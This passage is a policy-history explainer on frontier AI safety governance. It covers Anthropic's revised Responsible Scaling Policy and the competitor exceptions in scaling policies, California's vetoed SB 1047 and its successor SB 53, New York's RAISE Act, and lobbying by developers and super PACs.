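Anthropic gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its tests could not show that a model had crossed a threshold clearly enough to persuade governments or rivals to act. Politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards needed for more capable models might be impossible for one company to implement alone, since RAND describes its highest security level as currently unachievable and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could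 have defined the higher standards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

In place of the old commitment, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. At first it required an outside review only when a report covered one of those very capable models and had been significantly redacted. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request a review in other cases. Earlier that month it had clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit.

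### The older allowances for competition

METR's original proposal included the idea that a developer might carry on because its rivals had not stopped. METR feared that RSPs would slow cautious companies while careless ones rushed ahead. It suggested that a developer could continue if it judged the risk from others' scaling unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the state that it was using this exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

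*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) says that under Anthropic's first policy, the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version had a much broader exception, which applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised in that case to put significant effort into urging the US government to act.

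OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under it, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

The third version of Anthropic's policy keeps some of METR's conditions. If the company goes ahead partly because its competitors are creating the same risks, it must explain the comparison in its risk report and list what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and the trust must approve the report. The policy omits METR's condition that a developer exhaust the alternatives first. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's second version began with strict safeguards, which the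 company could lower if competitors did not match them, while the third begins with weaker ones and adds to them if competitors do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

### Was the old policy a promise?

Much of the anger about the change came from people who believed that Anthropic had bound itself. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of Karnofsky's post said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. Others said people had relied on the policy when choosing jobs. In a long essay, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz examined whether the company had broken its promises.

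Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed for revision and had an exception for competition, and that a voluntary pause was never one of his main aims. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. The text of the policy gives him a good case, at least from the second version onwards. But a company that lets people rely on a stronger reading of its policy than the text supports gets the benefit of a promise without having to keep it, and it is hard to blame those who feel misled.

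He argues that the change lets Anthropic be more honest about the risk by removing a severe penalty. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop for years. This created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were good enough. He felt that pressure, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements. He also doubts that any frontier developer would pause for long because of a policy like this, and would rather say so than wait for companies to abandon their commitments at the last moment.

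Gallagher cites the same pressure as evidence that companies shouldn't judge themselves. She quotes two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would drop their RSPs as soon as the policies got in the way. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced returns. If a company is tempted to misread its own tests, one remedy is to remove the penalty for a bad result, and another is to have someone else interpret the tests. Anthropic has mostly done the first, though its plans for outside review partly address the second.

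Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance at the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They saw three options for a company that could not meet its own standards: stop and fall behind, keep the commitment and use the exception, or drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the third. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, that a critical report would cause much less alarm than a pause, and that other companies may weaken their policies without adopting the new reports. They also argue that if Anthropic thinks only collective action can solve the problem, it should be lobbying harder for regulation.

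The two sides agree on more than the tone of the dispute suggests. Gallagher thinks Anthropic's policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, which is close to the company's own explanation. Karnofsky agrees that "we can't leave this up to the companies". They disagree mainly about whether a commitment that a company would probably abandon under pressure is worth having in the meantime. Such a commitment might have delayed a dangerous model, or at least meant that the company faced consequences for releasing it. Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 suggests that commitments do the most good when they are demanding but achievable. But Anthropic met that standard without pausing, so its experience doesn't show whether the threat of a pause would have worked at a higher level.

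Hubinger's plan for governments to turn voluntary RSPs into strict regulation did not work out as hoped either. California and New York have since required large developers to publish safety frameworks, but Karnofsky sees nothing close to a law that would make a company pause or adopt specific, ambitious safeguards. In his experience, policymakers care a great deal about what is feasible without slowing the industry, so it is much easier to require what developers already do. If he is right, developers can influence the law without taking a position on any bill, because their voluntary practices limit what legislators consider reasonable.

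### A pause without a rule

Nine months after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). It planned to use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that better protect model weights. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained models in its own AI research. Amodei (2026) set out voluntary steps alongside proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

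Amodei said that the delay in training was proactive and not a response to a particular danger. No threshold in the policy seems to have required it. The decision is evidence that Anthropic would sometimes slow down even when it was free not to, especially since the company had just gone public and had new shareholders to satisfy. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if a model proved dangerous and stopping meant losing its place at the frontier. Six weeks is also about a quarter of the pause that the Future of Life Institute had asked of every developer in 2023, and Anthropic chose when the delay would start and how long it would last.

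## SB 1047 and whether developer opposition caused the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to require AI companies to take safety measures. Companies can remove limits they set themselves, and Wiener wanted a legal requirement because, he said, "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years". Three nonprofits sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Both houses of the legislature passed it by wide margins that August, over the objections of several frontier developers, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

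Developers' opposition to SB 1047 may not have caused the veto. Many other people also opposed the bill, and the reasons Newsom gave were mostly different from the developers'.

### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds, but it could not have lowered the cost thresholds.

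The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if its conduct would be a serious crime in a person. A developer would have had these main duties:

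- Safety protocol: before training, write down how it would test the model, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. It then had to follow the protocol, review it every year and publish a redacted copy.
- Shutdown: be able to stop the training promptly, along with every copy of the model under its control. Copies that other people had downloaded and ran themselves did not count.
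- Release: keep the model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
- Audits: from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report.
- Incidents: tell the attorney general within 72 hours of learning about a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights.
- Whistleblowers: let employees report violations to the state. The protection also extended to employees who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm when their employer had broken no law.

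The attorney general could sue a developer that failed to take reasonable care. A court would consider how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model just above the threshold, that meant about $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only to violations that caused harm or created an imminent risk. For other violations, the attorney general could ask for a court order.

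Much of what the bill required resembled what the leading developers had already promised. Mowshowitz summarised the required safeguards as mostly having a policy, saying what it was and following it, but the legal consequences were new. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told The Markup, in *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), that companies were fighting the bill because "liability is alien to tech". Gandhi was campaigning for the bill and so was not neutral, but his account would explain why companies resisted a bill that resembled their own policies.

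### Where the developers stood

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August to oppose the bill. Its main objection was that rules for frontier models affect national security and competition with China and so belong to the federal government, which no amendment to a state bill could have resolved. It also predicted that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because although OpenAI objected to giving state bodies responsibility for national security risks, it did not say that any of the safety measures was wrong.

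The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a letter that Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, sent to Wiener in June. Sherman complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because companies and governments were still working out how to test models. He also thought the bill was unrealistic about open models, such as Llama, which other people can download and modify. Meta argued that developers would be less willing to release such models if they feared liability for what others did with them.

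Google warned lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup, which quotes letters from Google and Meta. ThePrint attributes a very similar warning to Meta, perhaps by mistake. Both companies' formal positions were at one point milder than these letters suggest. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* cites an Assembly committee analysis that listed Google as opposed unless amended and Meta as having "concerns".

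Elon Musk supported SB 1047 in a post on X in late August, calling the decision "a tough call", KQED reported. The post was only a statement of public approval, but the law would probably have covered his own company, xAI.

Anthropic became more favorable to the bill over the summer. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as it stood. It promised to support the bill if legislators made every change on a long list, but said it "may or may not" do so if they made only some. They made about half, and on 21 August Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs.

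That second letter stopped short of endorsing the bill or asking Newsom to sign it. Anthropic set out the bill's advantages and disadvantages to help him decide, listed the requests that legislators had refused, and described principles for any law that might replace or supplement SB 1047. It also partly blamed the bill's supporters for the opposition, saying they had underrated the need to avoid unnecessary burdens until very late. Newsom could have quoted the letter to justify a veto almost as easily as to justify signing.

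Anthropic viewed the bill itself more favourably than this caution suggests. It said that some companies still had no safety protocol and that nothing prevented the others from misleading the public about theirs. It said that requiring protocols and honesty about them would be "a major improvement, with very little downside". It also thought companies like itself could manage the burden, and it doubted that Congress would act in time, which answered the main argument in OpenAI's letter of the same day.

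### What the August amendments changed

Wiener amended the bill substantially in mid-August, as it left the Appropriations Committee. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that he said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains the amendments. The overview and the final text show how much of what Anthropic requested in July made it into the bill.

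| Anthropic's request | Result in the final bill |
|---|---|
| Let the state act before any harm only over missing, false or ignored protocols, or imminent catastrophe | Partly met: penalties required harm or imminent risk, but the attorney general could seek a court order over any violation |
| Make the quality of a developer's protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Met |
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Mostly met: its main powers went to an existing agency, but a supervisory board remained and grew from five members to nine |
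| Drop the rule on uniform prices for computing power and AI models | Met |
| Drop references to perjury | Met |
| Ask for less precise and reproducible test plans before training | Partly met: developers would record specific tests before release, still in enough detail for others to repeat them |
| Drop identity checks on cloud companies' largest customers | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | Refused |
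| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Refused |
| Remove whistleblower duties concerning contractors | Mostly refused: contractors could use the developer's reporting channel and not build their own |
| Remove the open-ended category of other grave harms | Refused |

Anthropic wasn't solely responsible for the changes it got. More than 130 start-up founders had signed a letter claiming that the bill could send software developers to jail. That claim arose from the perjury clause, so removing the clause also addressed their objection. In July, Wiener told an audience at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, that he was open to abolishing the new division. Calvin says the pricing rule was dropped after complaints from both start-ups and larger companies.

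Developers of open models also got a concession. Anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would have no duties under the bill, and no agency could lower that figure. Anthropic had asked for a threshold of $10 million or a tenth of the original model's cost, whichever was greater.

Some changes made the bill stricter. Developers would have to publish their audit reports rather than send them only to the state. Auditors would face binding rules, and penalties for knowingly misrepresenting their findings. A California State Assembly committee had proposed the audits, to begin in 2028. The California Legislature's *Bill Text* from before the August changes kept that date, but the final bill moved it up to 2026. Calvin does not mention this change, and it is unclear who wanted it. In its July letter, Anthropic had not asked legislators to remove the audits, though it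 later worried that badly designed ones might neglect the core safety questions.

Apart from Anthropic's change of view, the concessions brought Wiener little new support from developers. Within a week, OpenAI opposed the amended bill, as did two Democratic members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged the effort to improve the bill but still found "substantial problems" with its basic design.

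### Two houses and one governor

The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amendments by 30 to 9 the next day. Eight more senators opposed the bill in August than in May, although the amendments had made it easier on developers in most respects. The campaign against the bill may have won over a few legislators, but it still passed comfortably, so if developers' opposition decided the outcome, it did so by influencing Newsom.

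Opponents appealed to Governor Newsom before the legislature's final vote. On 15 August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Lofgren and Eshoo, wrote to him about the bill. According to OpenAI's letter, they urged him to veto it if it passed the Assembly in its current form. OpenAI sent him a copy of that letter. On 30 August, the day after the final vote, two technology trade associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), asked him for a veto on behalf of thousands of companies. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* carried a similar request from eight groups, including Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta had launched, also favoured a veto.

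Companies could leave some of the lobbying against SB 1047 to their trade associations. Transformer reported that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were all either lobbying against the bill themselves or members of groups that were. Membership in such a group is weak evidence of a company's own position, as Anthropic's inclusion shows.

Wiener needed a majority in each house and then Newsom's signature, so opponents who lost in both houses could still defeat the bill through a veto. Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each house. The Senate's 30 votes for the bill met that threshold, but the Assembly's 48 were six short.

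The governor is also the official most exposed to structural power, companies' ability to invest elsewhere, because he answers for the whole state's economy while a legislator represents one district. Newsom began the argument in his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The three sponsors used almost the same figure in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) to argue that the veto was a setback for the whole world.

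The threat to leave California was weaker than it sounded. SB 1047 would have applied to any developer doing business in the state, so a company that moved its headquarters to Texas would still have been covered unless it also stopped offering its models to Californians. Wiener also recalled that technology companies had predicted an exodus when California passed its privacy law in 2018, and that none followed. Newsom did not say how seriously he took the threat.

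The cause of the veto is harder to identify than the cause of a legislative vote because a single governor made the decision once, which leaves researchers no one to compare him with. In a vote of 120 legislators, they can compare those who received donations from technology companies with those who did not, or members from Silicon Valley with members from farming districts.

### Newsom's reasons

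In his veto message, Newsom argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a risky setting. He thought such rules should be based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

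The complaint about small models has some merit. Because the $100 million threshold was part of the statute, the state agency could not have extended the law to a cheap model that turned out to be dangerous. That is a reason to regulate some small models as well, but it does not justify leaving the largest ones without such rules in the meantime.

Newsom's reasons for the veto don't match the developers' objections very well. OpenAI mainly argued that Washington should regulate frontier models. Newsom rejected the claim that California had no role, and said a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. Google and Meta complained that the bill would burden AI development too much, while Newsom objected that its thresholds covered too few models. Anthropic had considered it an advantage that the thresholds largely exempted smaller companies.

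Newsom's reasons overlap somewhat with the opponents' arguments. His wish for a firmer scientific basis resembles Meta's complaint about missing standards. His point about risky settings resembles an argument from the bill's opponents, reported by Fortune (2024), that it should focus on how people use models rather than on the models themselves. His reasoning most closely matches that of Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In a statement the House Science Committee Democrats published after the veto, she praised Newsom and said that any framework for AI risk should be "based on empirical data", as she had argued in her letters. She still wanted federal regulation, so Newsom hadn't fully adopted her position.

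A governor may give reasons in a veto message that sound better than the ones that moved him. Newsom's later conduct casts doubt on at least one of his stated reasons, his objection to regulating by size. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, whose thresholds also depend on computing power and company revenue. He may have changed his mind, since an expert group he had convened reported in between. But SB 53 also required much less of developers, which suggests that how much SB 1047 required of them mattered more to him than his message implied.

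Some of Newsom's doubts came before the main public opposition from developers, which is evidence against their letters alone having caused the veto. At an AI symposium in May, he warned that California could put itself "in a perilous position" if it regulated too much, though he also said that the state had an obligation to lead and that it mattered to respond to AI pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton who were calling for regulation. Meta wrote its letter in June and OpenAI in August. Private lobbying may have come before Newsom's doubts, however, as Wiener's own office had been hearing from the technology industry since the previous autumn.

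### The other opponents

Start-ups and investors were among the bill's loudest critics, although the cost threshold would have exempted nearly all start-ups. In a letter that Y Combinator circulated, they said that vague language in the bill could "kill California tech". Many start-ups build products on free open models and stood to lose if Meta stopped releasing them. Their opposition helped turn a dispute about a few very rich companies into one about small businesses, but Newsom mentioned neither start-ups nor open models in his veto message. Investors were also not entirely separate from the developers, since Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz both owned stakes in OpenAI, as Transformer notes.

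Academics disagreed about the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, warned that restricting open models would be a "death knell" for academic AI. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, which also opposed the bill, quoted her at length. Li feared that developers would hesitate to build on programs that someone might later delete. Her warning came before the August amendments, and the final text largely addressed this concern by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control.

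On the other side, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it required no licence to train a model. Newsom could find eminent researchers to support either decision, so academic opinion as a whole can't have forced him to veto the bill.

Newsom may have given Li's view particular weight. On the day of the veto, he announced that leading experts would help the state develop its approach to AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), and Li was one of them. That suggests he trusted her, but it would also fit with his having rejected the bill for other reasons and wanting a respected critic of it to help design the replacement.

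The opposition from Congress was more unusual. In a letter on 7 August, Lofgren told Wiener that she rarely contacted the state legislature about its bills (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The eight members who wrote to Newsom the following week included Ro Khanna, whose district is in Silicon Valley. They thought it unreasonable to expect developers to control completely what users did with open-source software (Roll Call, 2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" (Silicon Republic, *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill*, 2024).

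Opposition from these senior Democrats made a veto much safer for Newsom. He could reject a bill from a senator in his own party without appearing to have simply sided with technology companies. OpenAI clearly valued their opposition, since it quoted Lofgren and cited Pelosi to support its own case. It is harder to say whether developers had first persuaded them. Lofgren and Khanna represented areas with many technology companies, and they could have reached the same view by talking to constituents or from their own knowledge of the subject.

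Politico had reported a suggestion that Pelosi opposed the bill because Wiener might run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. KQED quotes Pelosi denying that her position had anything to do with elections.

Newsom's political interests are the hardest explanation to test because ambition could have led him to either decision. A governor considering higher office would have had reasons to keep the goodwill of technology donors and of Pelosi, but also reasons to sign, since the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 Hollywood figures supported the bill. Before the vote, his office said only that he would judge the bill on its merits, and none of his public statements reveals a political calculation. His conversations with developers, donors and party leaders might settle the question, but they are not public.

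Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) listed technology companies, prominent researchers and members of Congress together as the opposition that preceded the veto. One way to separate their effects is to imagine the developers taking a different position. If OpenAI, Google and Meta had all asked Newsom to sign, the trade associations would probably have been quieter, and he would have found it hard to argue that the bill threatened innovation. A veto would have been much less likely. If the same companies had stayed silent, he would still have faced Pelosi, Li, the start-ups and his own doubts from May, and he might well have vetoed the bill. Developers' opposition probably made the veto more likely, but the evidence doesn't establish that Newsom would have signed without it.

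## SB 53 and the RAISE Act, rewritten before they were accepted

Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and no frontier developer had registered against it. But Wiener had left out much of what companies fought in SB 1047, and legislators cut SB 53 again shortly before the final vote. Its passage is therefore weaker evidence that a developer's backing gets a bill through than it appears in a simple tally of endorsements and outcomes. New York's RAISE Act was similarly rewritten three months later.

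Suppose a bill contains five duties, and its author removes three that companies strongly oppose. A company may then endorse what is left, and the governor may sign it. Counting bills would show one proposal endorsed and adopted, even though only two of its five duties became law. Comparing the bill's versions shows how much the outsiders obtained, and the dates of the cuts give some idea of whom the author was trying to satisfy.

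### The governor's experts

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report on how to regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly criticised SB 1047, led the work with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which they led, published its final report in June 2025.

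The group focused mainly on transparency. It compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had hidden their knowledge that smoking caused lung cancer, and argued that developers likewise know the most about the risks of their own products. It recommended requiring developers to report serious incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It also suggested that whistleblower protection might cover dangerous conduct that broke no law, and it favoured third-party assessments.

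Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January, and the Senate had passed it 37 to 0. In July, a few weeks after the report came out, he amended it to require developers to publish safety protocols and a report on each model they released. He ended one message announcing the changes with the words "No liability," according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

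Basing the bill on the report made it harder for Newsom to refuse, since he had asked for expert evidence in his veto message and had chosen the experts who wrote the report. The Center for AI Safety wrote in *AI Safety Newsletter #63* that he was more likely to sign SB 53 for this reason, and because the bill required only transparency. The centre is not neutral, as its sister organisation had sponsored SB 1047, but its reasoning is sound.

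The final bill departed from some of the report's advice. The group had advised against using general measures of company size to decide which developers to cover, because small companies such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek can build influential and possibly dangerous models. SB 53 nevertheless reserves its heavier duties for companies with high revenues. The group had also stressed independent evaluation, but the final bill doesn't require it.

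### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

The table covers the main safety duties. SB 53 also kept SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, and dropped the supervisory board and the identity checks on large cloud customers.

| Provision | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 | Change and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Write it before training, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Write it, follow it and publish it, with redactions allowed | Mostly kept, with less prescribed content; in the bill from July 2025 |
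| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including theft of a model's weights | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger; theft counts only if it leads to death or injury | Weakened: longer deadline in July, narrower definition in September |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees, with a reporting channel open to contractors | Protection for employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | Weakened: contractors lost their protection in September |
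| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None, but developers must describe how they use outside assessors | Dropped: a committee added audits from 2030 in July, and the September amendments removed them |
| Liability | The state could sue over a failure to take reasonable care against critical harm | The state can sue over missing or false documents, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework | Dropped by July |
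| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | Allowed, with a published summary of the risk assessments | Dropped by July |
| Shutdown | Developers had to be able to shut down copies under their control | No such duty | Dropped by July; a committee then asked only for disclosure |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, then up to 30% | Up to $1 million per violation | Weakened: the maximum was $10 million until September |

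Four of the eight provisions disappeared and three survived in a weaker form. This count is crude because the provisions aren't equally important, but it describes the outcome better than counting SB 53 as one bill passed.

The cuts came in two stages, probably for different reasons. Wiener had already dropped liability, the ban on releasing dangerous models and the shutdown duty when he published the July version. The most obvious explanation is the governor's veto of the earlier bill, since Wiener needed the same governor to sign this one. Developers may have influenced these cuts indirectly, if their opposition contributed to the veto.

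The working group's report can't explain the September cuts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had used the report to strengthen the bill on 16 July. It added annual audits and required developers to disclose the level of ability at which they considered a model dangerous and to report imminent threats within 24 hours. It delayed the audits until 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Amendments of 5 September then removed the audits.

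The same amendments narrowed other parts of the bill, according to the committee's September analysis. Developers would no longer publish their assessments of the risks from models used inside the company, but would send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general would lose the power to change which developers the law covers, and a state department would make recommendations to the legislature. A developer that made a false statement about its risks would have a defence if it had acted reasonably and in good faith.

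Some changes were unfavorable to the companies. The July text counted an incident as catastrophic if it killed or seriously injured more than 100 people, and the September text lowered the threshold to 50. Requiring any account of the risks from internal use is also significant, because a model can cause harm before its developer releases it.

### What the companies asked for

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last amendments and five days before the Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 8. Its letter of support contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year. Anthropic preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. It also argued that, without a legal requirement, competition might tempt developers to weaken their safety and disclosure programmes.

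Anthropic's letter suggests that the September cuts did not win it over, despite their timing. Most of the provisions Anthropic praised were already in the July text, including the published frameworks, the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and the whistleblower protections. Anthropic had not asked legislators to remove the audits from SB 1047 either. It may have been willing to support SB 53 before September and waited for a settled text, or it may have asked privately for some of the changes.

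Sources disagree on whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) and *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) both report that it did, but the committee's list of registered positions has OpenAI on neither side. The main document is a letter OpenAI sent Newsom in August 2025, about a month before the final vote. According to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*, the letter did not name the bill. It asked California to treat companies as complying with the state's safety rules if they met federal or European standards.

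Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente con Hugging Face* concludes that OpenAI had no documented opposition to SB 53 to withdraw. That is the most accurate description of its formal position, though its letter to Newsom was not neutral. If Newsom had accepted the letter's argument, a company could have met California's requirements by following rules written elsewhere. OpenAI sought changes to the state's approach without publicly opposing the bill, but people who remembered its open opposition to SB 1047 may have missed the difference.

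OpenAI may have got part of what it wanted. The final bill lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal rule in place of the state's own requirements if the federal rule is at least as strict. The committee's summary of the July text doesn't mention this power. But European rules don't qualify, and others besides OpenAI complained about overlapping laws. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that the industry's complaints concerned paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state rules, and that companies mostly raised them in Wiener's office rather than in public.

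Google and Meta are also missing from the register. Trade groups including the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association opposed SB 53 outright. On the five-step scale of endorsement, the two companies best fit the step where a developer stays silent while trade groups oppose, although it is unclear how far the groups spoke for them.

CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association sent a joint letter asking for amendments to SB 53. Their first complaint was that the bill ignored dangerous models from small developers. They cited the working group on this point, and Newsom had made a similar criticism of SB 1047. They also wanted the bill to clarify that developers were not responsible for models that others had substantially modified, to rely on existing whistleblower law, and to give companies at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing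 a penalty. They considered even the reduced maximum penalty of $1 million excessive for a paperwork error. The groups thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" but still held their position as of the committee's hearing on 11 September. Newsom signed the bill with the revenue threshold, the separate whistleblower rules and the $1 million maximum intact.

The committee attributed the cuts to opposition concerns, but nobody has shown which company or group obtained which cut. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the committee withheld any records of its direct communications with Wiener and his staff, as the law allowed. When the newspaper interviewed Wiener in November, he could not recall key details of the final changes.

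### New York starts stronger and settles near California

Two Democrats, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, introduced New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in March 2025, and the legislature passed it in June. The bill would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a rule that Wiener was about to leave out of SB 53.

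Governor Kathy Hochul then took almost all the time she had to decide on the bill, which would have died if she had not signed it by the end of the year. The technology industry lobbied against it during those months, and Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of its text with language modelled on SB 53. Legislators resisted but eventually agreed to use the California law as a base while keeping some stricter provisions. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature pass the agreed changes in the new year. Signing a bill in return for later amendments is an established practice in New York, which lets a governor claim a new law while changing much of what it requires.

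| Provision | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE Act with Hochul's amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computation | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
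| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amended act goes beyond SB 53 in two other ways. Developers must describe their safety measures "in detail", while California asks them to describe their approach. New York will also have a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, funded by the largest developers. The negotiations added some supervision but removed the ban and most of the penalties.

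California's compromise became the starting point for New York's. In September, Winshell (2025) suggested in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the New York bill might withstand lobbying better than California's had. The bill did so on the reporting deadline, but Hochul could point to SB 53 as a weaker law that another large state had already enacted and a leading developer had endorsed. A concession in one state can therefore affect the next state's law without any company having to win it again.

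OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, hoped the two state laws would inspire Congress to build on them. By then the legislature had already passed the bill, in June, and settled its terms with Hochul, so these statements can't explain its passage. The companies might have reassured Hochul if they had told her the same thing privately. As far as is known, Google and Meta did not publicly welcome the law at the time.

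### The campaign against Alex Bores

OpenAI supported the act, but its president, Greg Brockman, was a major funder of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that also received major funding from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. In November 2025, while Hochul was still considering the RAISE Act, the network announced that it would oppose Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan.

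Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. He was the only candidate it had opposed. Super PACs that favour stronger AI safety rules spent well over twice as much supporting him. On 23 June 2026 he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, with about 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39%.

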